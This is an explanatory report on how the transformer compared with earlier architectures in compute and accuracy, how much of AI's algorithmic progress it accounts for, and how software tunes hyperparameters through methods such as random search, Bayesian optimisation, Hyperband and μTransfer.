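*Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017), one of the transformer's competitors, had already replaced recurrence with convolutions, which combine each word with a few neighbours and can process all positions in parallel. But its English–French model could use only the last 25 words of its own translation as context, and took about 37 days to train on eight GPUs.

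| System | German BLEU | French BLEU | FLOP, German | FLOP, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM system | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Convolutional network | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Eight convolutional networks combined | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer (base) | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer (big) | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

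The German result is clearer because the base transformer beat every earlier system, including the combined ones, with about a third of the compute of the single convolutional network. For French, the base model scored below the earlier systems, and the big model needed about a sixth of the compute of Google's LSTM system. Vaswani and colleagues give the big model's French score as 41.8 in their abstract but 41.0 in their results section. At 41.0, it would rank behind the combined networks but ahead of every single network.

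Vaswani and colleagues estimated the FLOP figures by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and an assumed speed for each type of GPU, so the figures include time when the chips were idle. They are best read as the GPU time reserved for training, adjusted for the chips' speed. BLEU is also imperfect, because a higher score doesn't always mean a better translation. Google's researchers had once raised their system's French score from 40.35 to 41.16, and human raters saw no improvement. The transformer's two-point lead in German is stronger evidence of better translation because the gap is larger.

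For researchers, the training time may have mattered more than the scores. A base model took 96 GPU-hours, so the 250,000 GPU-hours that Britz and colleagues used would have been enough to train about 2,600 base models on the P100. Vaswani and colleagues could test well over a dozen variants, changing the number of heads, layers and other settings one at a time.

### One pretrained model for many tasks

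The first transformers still learned a single task from examples of that task. With pretraining, a model first learns from a large amount of ordinary text, which nobody has to label, and then gets a short round of further training, called fine-tuning, on each task. Researchers had already pretrained LSTMs this way, but the method worked better with transformers.

In 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained the first GPT, a 12-layer transformer, to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books (*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*). To adapt it to a new task, they added one output layer and trained the model further on the task's examples, usually needing only three passes through them. The fine-tuned models set records on nine of twelve tests, which included answering exam questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

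"Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training" tested how much of the gain came from pretraining and how much from the architecture. Over eight tests, the pretrained transformer averaged 74.7 points, an LSTM pretrained in the same way averaged 69.1, and a transformer without pretraining averaged 59.9. Pretraining therefore contributed more than the architecture did. The LSTM had only one layer, so a stronger one might have narrowed the gap with the transformer.

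Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) kept the transformer in *BERT* but changed the pretraining task. They picked 15% of the tokens, hid most of these and trained the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. On a standard set of language tests, GPT averaged 75.1, a BERT model of the same size averaged 79.6, and a BERT model three times as large averaged 82.1. BERT also had more training text than GPT, but when Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right version on the same text as BERT, it did worse on every task they checked.

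Sharing pretrained models saved other researchers a lot of computation. Pretraining GPT took a month on eight GPUs, but OpenAI pointed out that this had to be done only once, and it released the model so that others could skip the step. Starting from a pretrained BERT, anyone could reproduce any of the results in Devlin and colleagues' paper in at most an hour on a single cloud TPU. A group with a new idea about question answering no longer had to design a special network and train it from scratch. It could also run its text through BERT once, store the output and try out many small models on it. On the task of finding names in text, this method scored only 0.3 points below fine-tuning the whole model. These savings depend on someone paying for the pretraining and sharing the result.

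### From text to images and proteins

A transformer works on any data that can be written as a sequence of vectors. Program code needs no adaptation because it is already text, but images take more work. OpenAI trained *Image GPT*, which uses the architecture of GPT-2, a larger successor to GPT, to predict the next pixel instead of the next word. It learned features good enough to match or beat the best specialised networks on several image-recognition tests.

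That generality required much more computation. One version took about 2,500 days of GPU time, while a convolutional network with similar results took about 70. The researchers also had to shrink the pictures to between 32 and 64 pixels on a side because attention requires so much computation. Going from 32 to 64 quadruples the number of pixels and multiplies the computation for attention by sixteen.

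In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) reduced the computation by cutting each image into square patches and treating each patch as one token. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, there are 256 times fewer tokens than pixels and about 65,000 times fewer pairs to compare. After pretraining on large image collections, their model performed very well compared with the best convolutional networks and took substantially less compute to train.

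The transformer needed a bigger change to work on proteins. AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape, takes in a table of related protein sequences from different species. Its main component is the Evoformer, which *Toward the appropriate interpretation of Alphafold2* describes as a derivative of the transformer. Comparing every entry in the table with every other would take too much computation, so the Evoformer applies attention along the rows and columns separately. For 100 sequences of 300 amino acids, this cuts the number of comparisons from 900 million to about 12 million.

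AlphaFold2 won the 2020 round of the main competition in protein structure prediction with a total score of 244.0, against 92.1 for the runner-up, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. The transformer was only part of the reason. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* also lists components based on the physics and geometry of proteins, and new training methods.

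Researchers can now apply a training method from one field to another. AlphaFold2 learns partly by filling in hidden entries in its table of protein sequences, much as BERT learns by filling in hidden words. OpenAI's researchers tried the same task on images by hiding 15% of the pixels, and the resulting models did very well after fine-tuning. Engineering work can also be reused. Attention consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a faster kernel for it can speed up experiments on text, images and proteins.

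## How much of AI's progress is owed to the transformer?

### A common unit for better methods

In 2017 the base transformer beat Google's LSTM system at English–German translation with about a seventh of the compute. That comparison covered only one task and one competing system, and language models have become far larger since. To judge how much of the later progress depended on the transformer, researchers need a common unit for comparing very different improvements.

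Most estimates use the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an improved method cuts the compute needed to reach the same loss. If an old method needs 10²⁰ FLOP and a new one needs 10¹⁹, the gain is 10.

Models from different years rarely have the same loss, so researchers also have to estimate how a model would have done with more or less compute. For this they use a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs. DeepMind researchers published the best-known one in 2022, along with a model called Chinchilla:

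L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. The 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model gets, because no model can predict text perfectly. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP.

A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58. Making both ten times as large lowers the loss to 2.13 but takes 100 times the compute. Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, a method that lowers it by a few per cent can have the same effect as several times the compute.

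### Estimates from historical models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected published results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which parameters and data become more effective each year, so a newer model performs like an older one with more of each. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months.

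From 2014 to 2023, that pace adds up to a gain of about 22,000-fold, but the total is very sensitive to the pace. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from about 5 to 14 months. Over the same period, the shorter time would give a gain of roughly 8 million-fold and the longer one roughly 300-fold. Ho and colleagues call the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation, and no comparison in their data shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold.

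Other estimates of the pace are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the eight-month estimate with a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which implies six months, and a study of prices, which implies seven and a half. But when *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual pairs of models directly, its estimates varied very widely.

Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement to larger models and datasets, and 5% to 40% to better algorithms. To estimate the transformer's contribution, they added a term to their formula that lowers the reducible part of the loss for transformers only. The best fit was a 4.6% reduction, equivalent to using 7.2 times the compute (confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7). On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of the factor of 22,000, or nearly two years of progress at the usual pace.

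Later authors sometimes attribute a much higher figure for the transformer, 60, to the same study. It may come from someone else's result, cited by Ho and colleagues, that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 LSTM at English–French translation with 61 times less compute. That comparison also includes three years of other improvements. The 60 could also come from a different version of the study, since the conference abstract gives a different 90% interval for the halving time, 2 to 22 months. Of the two figures for the transformer, only the 7.2 comes with a documented calculation.

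The historical method can also be biased, because its formula treats all laboratories in a given year as having equally good algorithms, while laboratories choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that the bias can go either way. The formula overstates progress if laboratories with better methods get by with less data, and understates it if those laboratories also have the largest datasets.

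Whitfill suspects that the estimate of progress is too high because Ho and colleagues' fit gives an exponent on D of about 0.04 in the scaling law, while a reanalysis of the Chinchilla experiments, which kept the algorithm fixed, gives about 0.37. As a first pass, Whitfill estimates that the yearly rate of progress is about nine times too high. Applying that correction to the whole estimate would shrink the gain from 22,000-fold to about 3-fold, because dividing a growth rate by nine means taking the ninth root of the total. Experiments have found larger gains than that even in tiny models, so the correction is probably too big. Whitfill also warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

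### Training the old designs again

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training old and new designs themselves on the same web text. They began with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version. They found a gain of 1.87 from rescaling the numbers before attention instead of after it, 1.67 from a better rule for adjusting the parameters, and 1.44 from a newer way of marking word positions. Changing the learning rate schedule made little difference.

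These gains overlap. Multiplying them together with the gain from replacing the LSTM gives a prediction that the modern transformer needs 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that tests of single parts exaggerate each part's contribution, because an old part does worse in a modern design than in its original one.

The second experiment varied model size, using transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of about 1.6 to 20.5 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. At the compute levels of 2017, the estimated gap is about 77-fold.

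The gap widens because the transformer's loss falls faster as compute (C) grows. The part of the loss above an irreducible 1.9 falls in proportion to C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM. To reach the same loss, the LSTM therefore needs a multiple of the transformer's compute that grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in C raises that multiple by a factor of about 2.4. A transformer with four of its components returned to early versions had an exponent of −0.089, close to the modern one, so those later changes gave roughly the same gain at every size.

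Gundlach and colleagues found one other change whose value depends on scale, a new rule for dividing compute between parameters and training data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan had advised using most extra compute to add parameters. The Chinchilla researchers later found that parameters and data should grow in about equal proportion. For a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. A model that follows the Chinchilla rule can match the loss of the Kaplan model with 3.7 times less compute.

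Extending the fitted lines to that budget gives a total gain of about 3,360 over the LSTM. The gains multiply, so the fair way to divide the credit is to add their logarithms:

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and data | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else measured or estimated | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
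| Total | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale make up 88%. The transformer alone accounts for 72%, compared with about a fifth in Ho and colleagues' analysis. One likely reason for the difference is that Ho and colleagues gave the transformer a nearly constant advantage. Compute rose steadily over the same years, so they would have mistaken an advantage that grew with compute for general progress over time.

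### How far to trust the 352

The experiments were tiny. A loss of 5.3 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely ones. The largest training run took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule, so the 2023 figures are extrapolated more than 60,000-fold.

Over that distance, small errors in the exponents produce large errors in the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they let the measured losses shift too, the range widened to between 17 and 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain in both tests.

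The choice of LSTM also affects the comparison. Gundlach and colleagues used a single-layer network, after finding that two layers did worse at every size they tried, and they left out later variants. They acknowledge that better settings might improve how LSTMs scale. Researchers spent years learning to scale transformers, and nobody has made a similar effort for LSTMs. Training also traced the LSTM's errors back only 32 tokens, which may have kept it from learning longer connections. But every training sequence was only 128 tokens long, which gave the transformer little chance to use its advantage with distant words.

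Some of the other entries are uncertain too. Nobody knows how many developers followed Kaplan's rule. The "everything else" row includes a constant gain of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many small networks. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger gains, 7 at 10²² FLOP and 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP, both growing with compute. If these studies are right, even more of the progress depends on scale.

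The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is fairly strong. The growth is clear within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and earlier work on speech also found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs. The figure of 352 is much less certain, and even its order of magnitude could be wrong.

These estimates cover only pretraining, so they leave out reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to another tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

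### If the gains appear only at scale

A university group would have seen much slower progress from better algorithms than a large company, because the gains were smaller with less compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring to chips in ten years. Using an earlier version of their results, Forethought calculated that the gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400-fold with compute growing as it did, but would have been 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The halving time would then have been about 13 months instead of 7.

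The measured rate of progress also depends on the model used as the baseline. Suppose a company trains the same mixture-of-experts design every year with more compute and changes nothing else. Its methods appear to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not compared with an ordinary transformer, using Gundlach and colleagues' constant gain of 2. A steady historical trend in measured progress could therefore continue after researchers had stopped finding anything new.

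Earlier work on images and language found that small experiments can hide good ideas, which are easier to recognise in large ones. Forethought argues that even a badly built transformer would stand out today, because it might still be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, while a well-built one might be 1,000 times as efficient.

Progress in algorithms would not necessarily slow sharply if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for why that progress has been tied to growing compute. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that work well at large scale and little reason to look for ones that get more out of small runs. With compute fixed, researchers might search elsewhere and find different improvements. The historical record can't settle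 whether they would, because compute never stopped growing. The answer affects how far a shortage of compute would limit compounding gains.

### What if nobody had invented it?

Converting the gains into time gives a crude estimate of the delay. If the compute needed for a given loss halves every eight months, a 7.2-fold gain equals just under two years of progress, a 77-fold gain about four years and a 352-fold gain about five and a half. The delay would have been this long only if researchers had kept using LSTMs and found no substitute for the transformer.

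If the transformer had not been invented, researchers might well have found another architecture that made full use of GPUs. Attention and parallel convolutional networks both came before the transformer, and researchers had a strong incentive to keep looking because recurrent networks could not use GPUs fully.

In her essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Neural networks are one of her main examples. Researchers had worked out the central methods by the end of the 1980s, but the networks became dominant only after people began training them on GPUs built for video games. When an idea runs slowly on existing chips, researchers run fewer experiments on it and tune it less, so it can look worse than it is.

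The transformer partly fits this account, because its training speed comes from large matrix multiplications, which suit GPUs. But Gundlach and colleagues counted operations rather than time, and their transformer needed fewer operations to reach the same loss. It would therefore have trained faster even on a chip that ran both designs equally well. Hardware may still have helped indirectly, by leading researchers to spend years tuning the transformer.

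Newer rivals provide another test. A state-space model reads text with a fixed-size state, as an LSTM does, but its update is linear:

state after token t = A × (state after token t − 1) + B × (token t)

If the state starts empty, the result after three tokens is A²B × (token 1) + AB × (token 2) + B × (token 3). A computer can calculate these terms in parallel, so training no longer has to go one token at a time. The work grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the work for attention grows faster than that.

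Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, let the update depend on the current token, so the model could retain information selectively. It needed a special kernel that made little use of a GPU's matrix units. In 2024 Dao and Gu released Mamba-2, which restricts the form of A so that most of the calculation becomes matrix multiplication. Its core layer ran two to eight times as fast as Mamba's, and its state could be much larger. To compete with the transformer, Mamba had to use the chip in a more similar way, as one would expect from Hooker's argument.

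A fixed-size state still can't hold every detail of a long text. In 2024, NVIDIA researchers compared models with 8 billion parameters and found that pure Mamba models did worse than a transformer on tasks that required copying from the text. A hybrid of mostly Mamba-2 layers and a few attention layers beat the transformer by an average of 2.65 points on twelve standard tests.

Several recent open models are hybrids, which combine attention with a method that keeps a fixed-size state. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family uses Mamba-2 for this, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, from February 2026, uses a form of linear attention in three of every four layers. AI agents have also proposed linear-attention designs. The leading American companies don't publish their architectures, so outsiders can't tell how common hybrids are among the strongest models.

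These models suggest that researchers could have made a lot of progress without the exact design of 2017. Within a few years, someone would probably have found an efficient way to train on whole sequences in parallel. Attention looks harder to replace, since even the hybrids keep some of it. But the comparison favors the alternatives, because their designers could use large datasets, fast kernels and tuning methods that others had developed for transformers.

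### Building an architecture into a chip

So far, the hardware lottery has mostly been an accident, but Google may soon favor one architecture deliberately. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google Frozen chip* that the company is working on a server chip, informally called "Frozen v2", with the architecture of its Gemini models built into the circuits. Engineers could still load new weights, but they couldn't change the architecture. James (2026) reports in *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip with Gemini's architecture* that an earlier version would have fixed the weights too.

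The chip could reportedly produce 6 to 10 times as many tokens per unit of power as Google's latest TPUs. Google has not confirmed the project, and the chip would not be in use before 2028. Google has reportedly not yet decided how much of the model to build into the chip.

If the chip works as described, a new architecture that can't run on it would have to be 6 to 10 times as energy-efficient on ordinary chips to match Gemini's running costs. Researchers could still train and test other designs, because Google plans the chip as a separate line and would keep making TPUs. But a company that had filled its data centres with such chips would have a strong reason to keep the same architecture for its next model, even if its researchers had found a better one.

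## How does software tune the settings of a machine-learning model?

### A search in which every guess is a training run

After choosing an architecture, researchers still have to set the hyperparameters, and a poor choice can make a good network perform badly. If the learning rate is too low, training takes far too long, and if it is too high, the loss fluctuates or rises sharply. The best value depends on the network, the data and the other settings, so usually the only way to judge a value is to train a model with it.

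Tuning is therefore a search for the complete choice of settings, λ, that gives the lowest loss, f(λ). The software measures this loss by training a model with λ and testing it on validation examples kept out of the training data. Ordinary training uses calculus to work out which way to adjust each parameter, but a tuner typically gets only one number from each run, which may take hours or days. To search more efficiently, it has to choose better settings to try or use less computation on each one.

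### Why random guesses beat a grid

The simplest method is grid search, which tries every combination of a few values for each setting. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of settings, so four values for each of seven settings make 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations.

Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, proposed drawing each value at random instead. Suppose only one of two settings matters and the budget allows nine runs. A three-by-three grid tests three values of the important setting three times each, while nine random draws test nine different values of it.

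Bergstra and Bengio compared random search with grid search on eight image-sorting tasks, using a small network with seven settings. An earlier team had tuned the same kind of network with grids that averaged 100 runs per task. Random search matched or beat those grids with eight runs. Bergstra and Bengio found that only one to four of the seven settings had much effect on any one task. The learning rate always mattered, but the other important settings differed from task to task, so nobody could have designed a good small grid in advance.

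If good settings make up a share v of all the possibilities, the chance that T random runs include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − v)ᵀ

If v is 1%, 100 runs have a 63% chance of success and 300 runs have a 95% chance. Adding a setting makes v smaller only if the setting matters, so adding irrelevant ones doesn't increase the number of runs needed. If only the best quarter of each important setting's range is good enough, v is 1/16 with two important settings and 1/4,096 with six. Random search did less well on deep belief networks, an older type of network with 32 settings in this test. Compared with an expert who combined grids with manual tuning, it did equally well on four of seven datasets, better on one and worse on two.

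### Bayesian optimisation

Random search makes no use of earlier results when it picks the next settings. Bayesian optimisation does, and engineers have used it since the 1960s to design systems that are expensive to test. According to Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, interest among machine-learning researchers surged after Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012), in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, showed that it worked for neural networks. The method has four steps:

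1. Train models with a few settings, often random ones.
2. Fit a cheap statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For any untried settings, it gives a predicted loss μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures the uncertainty. The Gaussian process assumes that similar settings give similar losses, so σ is small near settings that the software has tried and larger further away.
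3. Use these predictions to calculate the expected improvement for many untried settings, and choose the settings with the highest value.
4. Train a real model with those settings, add the result to the data and go back to step 2.

The improvement is the amount by which a new loss beats the best one so far, or zero if it doesn't beat it. Averaging over the possible losses gives

EI = σ × (γΦ(γ) + φ(γ)), where γ = (best loss − μ)/σ

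Here Φ(γ) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below γ, and φ(γ) is the height of the bell curve at γ. Suppose the best loss so far is 2.50 and there are two candidates:

| Learning rate | Predicted loss | Standard deviation | γ | Chance of beating 2.50 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 2.48 | 0.02 | 1 | 84% | 0.022 |
| 0.03 | 2.60 | 0.20 | −0.5 | 31% | 0.040 |

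The software tries 0.03 next because, although it will probably do worse than the current best, it could do much better. If the real loss is 2.70, the updated model rules out 0.03 and values close to it, and 0.003 is likely to come next. A rule that picked the candidate most likely to improve would have chosen 0.003 straight away and might have kept making tiny gains in the same area.

Snoek and colleagues also adapted the method to how researchers work. Some settings make training slower, so one version divides the expected improvement by the predicted training time. Another chooses new settings before earlier runs finish, by averaging over the results those runs might produce.

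On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best published error rate from a human expert tuning one particular network was 18%. Snoek and colleagues' software cut the same network's error rate to 15.0%. In *Hyperband*, Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) could not reproduce the 15.0%, even with the settings Snoek and colleagues sent them. The *Hyperband* tuner reached 17.0%, so software did beat the expert, but perhaps by only one percentage point.

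Frazier says Bayesian optimisation works best with fewer than 20 settings, and typically with at most a few hundred runs. With many more settings, the standard versions do about as well as random search.

Another tuner, the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), splits past runs into a good group and the rest. It estimates how common each value is in each group, then picks settings that are common in the good group and rare in the other. It can also handle settings that exist only in some cases, such as the size of a third layer in a network that may have only two. Bergstra and colleagues introduced TPE in *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2011) and tested it on difficult deep belief networks, for which they had found random search unreliable. TPE and a Gaussian-process method both found significantly better settings than any previously reported.

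SMAC (sequential model-based algorithm configuration) replaces the Gaussian process with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each predict the loss. The average of their predictions is μ, and the spread of those predictions estimates the uncertainty. Decision trees work well for choices that have no natural order, such as which training algorithm to use.

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) searches for good settings without predicting losses. It draws a group of settings from a bell-shaped distribution, moves the centre of the distribution towards the settings that did best, and stretches it in the directions that have led to better results. Because it tests a whole group at a time, it suits laboratories that can run many experiments in parallel.

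### Stopping bad runs early

All of these methods can waste compute by training poor models to the end. A researcher watching the loss would often stop such runs after a few minutes. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) describes how to automate this with successive halving, an algorithm that other researchers had published in 2013 for a related problem. Successive halving trains many models briefly, drops the worse half, trains the rest for longer and repeats until one is left. It typically reached about the same accuracy as standard methods in a tenth of the time.

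Later versions often keep a third of the models instead of half. Starting with 81 settings, and counting training in epochs (full passes through the training data), the budget is:

| Round | Settings | Epochs for each | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The whole search takes 405 epochs if each round restarts training from scratch, or 297 if the software saves the models and resumes training them. Training all 81 models for 81 epochs each would take 6,561.

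Early losses can mislead because a setting can start slowly and finish best, as a low learning rate sometimes does. Suppose two settings would end at losses of 2.4 and 2.5. Their order is certain only once each model's loss is within 0.05 (half the gap) of its final value, and nobody knows in advance when that will be. Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that early losses can never completely rule a setting out.

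Hyperband, introduced by Li and colleagues, hedges against this risk by running successive halving several times, varying the number of settings at the start and how long each is first trained. In their example, the first search is the one in the table. The others start with 27 settings for 3 epochs each, 9 settings for 9 epochs, 6 settings for 27 epochs, and 5 settings for the full 81 epochs with no early stopping. Together the five searches test 128 settings in 1,701 epochs, about a sixth of what training all 128 in full would take.

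Li and colleagues tested Hyperband on three image collections, with eight settings to tune. It was more than 20 times as fast as random search, and on CIFAR-10 it was more than ten times as fast as the Bayesian methods. But on photographs of house numbers, a version of SMAC with early stopping did better. On two of the three collections, repeating only the one of Hyperband's five searches that discards settings most aggressively beat everything else, including Hyperband. Running all five searches therefore makes Hyperband less efficient when early results are a good guide, as they were here.

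Later tuners combine these ideas. *Hyperparameter optimization in deep multi-target prediction* (2022) describes one that uses Bayesian optimisation to choose the settings and Hyperband to decide how long to train with each. *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (2018) addresses a problem on large clusters, where machines sit idle until the slowest run in a round finishes. Its method, ASHA, promotes a model as soon as it ranks near the top of the results so far, without waiting for the rest of the round.

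### From single settings to whole pipelines

A tuner can also choose the learning method, by treating the choice as one more setting. In 2013 Chris Thornton and colleagues released Auto-WEKA, which used SMAC and TPE to search over both the methods in WEKA, a popular collection of machine-learning software, and the hyperparameters of those methods. On 21 datasets, it often did much better than the standard ways of choosing and tuning a method.

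Auto-sklearn, by Matthias Feurer and colleagues, followed in 2015. Its search covered 15 types of classifier, 14 ways of processing the input features and four ways of preparing the data, with 110 hyperparameters in all. Its additions were to start from settings that had worked on similar datasets and to combine several of the models it trained instead of keeping only the best. Auto-sklearn won the first phase of an international AutoML competition.

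Automated tuning tools are most useful to people who have a modest dataset and little experience of machine learning. Li and colleagues ran experiments with the auto-sklearn framework on 117 datasets. They limited each search to one hour and each model to six minutes of training, which is too short for a large language model.

There is little evidence on which tuning methods people use today. In 2012, Bergstra and Bengio described a mix of grids and manual tuning as the most common approach, and in 2016 Li and colleagues wrote that practitioners often defaulted to grid or random search. Random search is still regularly used as a standard of comparison. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) calls it a critical baseline for judging new tuning methods, and *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) recommends it over grids for the same reason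 Bergstra and Bengio gave. Neither source shows how often researchers choose it over more advanced tuners.

### Tuning a model that is too expensive to train twice

In their image tests, Li and colleagues gave each tuner a budget equal to 50 full training runs. Training a language model with 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $2.2 million, so 50 runs would cost $110 million. Even the successive-halving search with 81 settings uses as much compute as five full runs, or $11 million, which a company would rather spend on a larger model.

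The obvious alternative is to tune a small model and copy its settings to the large one, but this can go badly wrong. Lingle (2024), in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, trained transformers of three widths, meaning the number of entries in each token's vector, with the usual rules for setting up a network. The losses were:

| Width | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.004 | Learning rate 0.016 |
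|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3.84 | 3.76 | 3.71 |
| 512 | 3.01 | 2.97 | 2.99 |
| 2,048 | 2.74 | 2.90 | 7.25 |

The best rate for the narrowest model, 0.016, wrecks the widest one.

Wider hidden layers need a lower learning rate because each of their outputs is a weighted sum of all the layer's inputs. With Adam, the most common training algorithm, one step changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the width. If these changes all push the sum in the same direction, a layer with 16 times as many inputs changes its output by 16 times as much. Dividing the hidden layers' learning rate by 16 cancels this out. The embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector, doesn't need this correction because it looks up one row of a table and adds nothing together.

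Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) turned this reasoning into a full set of rules, the maximal update parametrisation, or μP, in *Tensor Programs V*. For a transformer trained with Adam, the hidden layers' learning rate is inversely proportional to width, the embedding layer's stays fixed, and the output layer starts with smaller weights. The rules also divide attention scores by d, the number of entries in each key, instead of √d, because queries and keys become correlated during training, which makes their dot products grow in proportion to d.

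The tuning method built on these rules is μTransfer. Suppose a search on a model of width 256 finds a best learning rate of 0.004. In a model 16 times as wide, at 4,096, the hidden layers get 0.004/16 = 0.00025 and the embedding layer keeps 0.004. The large model then needs only one training run. Microsoft's *µTransfer* describes this as a way to tune networks "too expensive to train more than once".

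Yang and colleagues tuned a 40-million-parameter model and transferred the settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The search used 7% as much computing as training the large model. The large model performed better than the original GPT-3 of that size and was comparable to one twice as large. Some of that gain may have had other causes. The new model marked word positions differently from the original, and the team's retrained baseline used the old method by mistake. The team also trained the new model with 32-bit numbers and the baseline with 16-bit ones.

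A smaller experiment on translation is more convincing because both methods got the same amount of compute and the team repeated each search 25 times. That was enough compute for each search to test five settings on the full model or 64 on a model a quarter as wide. The median score was 35.00 BLEU when they tuned the full model directly and 35.33 with μTransfer. The bigger difference was in reliability. A quarter of the direct searches scored 33.62 or below, while the bottom quarter with μTransfer scored 35.27 or below. Training failed completely when the team copied the small model's settings without the new rules.

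Yang and colleagues did not check whether the transferred settings were the best ones for their largest model. Lingle ran this check for the learning rate by training models with 2 million to 10 billion parameters under μP. The same base learning rate worked best at every size. However, each rate tested was four times the last, and a test with more closely spaced rates showed a slight drift in the best rate.

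### Where transfer fails

Some settings don't carry over even in theory. Dropout and weight decay, which keep a model from fitting its training examples too closely, depend on both model size and the amount of data. Yang and colleagues also warn that μTransfer may not be enough when fine-tuning on a small dataset.

Lingle found that common design choices could also spoil the transfer of the learning rate, including the standard attention scale, the usual form of weight decay, and trainable scaling factors in the layers that keep numbers in a steady range. Each had a workaround, such as turning off weight decay in the small model only, but a team has to know the workarounds before it starts an expensive run.

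The theory behind μP is also less settled than its results suggest. It assumes a very wide network and comparatively few training steps, the reverse of how companies train language models. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) tested all 16 combinations of the four changes that separate μP from the standard rules. Adding just one of them to the standard rules, a higher learning rate for the embedding layer, gave about the same quality of transfer as all four. If this holds for larger models, many teams could get most of μP's benefit by changing one line of code.

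*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that μTransfer works mainly in the early stages of training, and that weight decay has to change with model size for the benefit to last. Kalra and Barkeshli found that weight decay made the loss at larger sizes easier to predict, but when the training data grew along with the model, it made a small error in the learning rate matter more.

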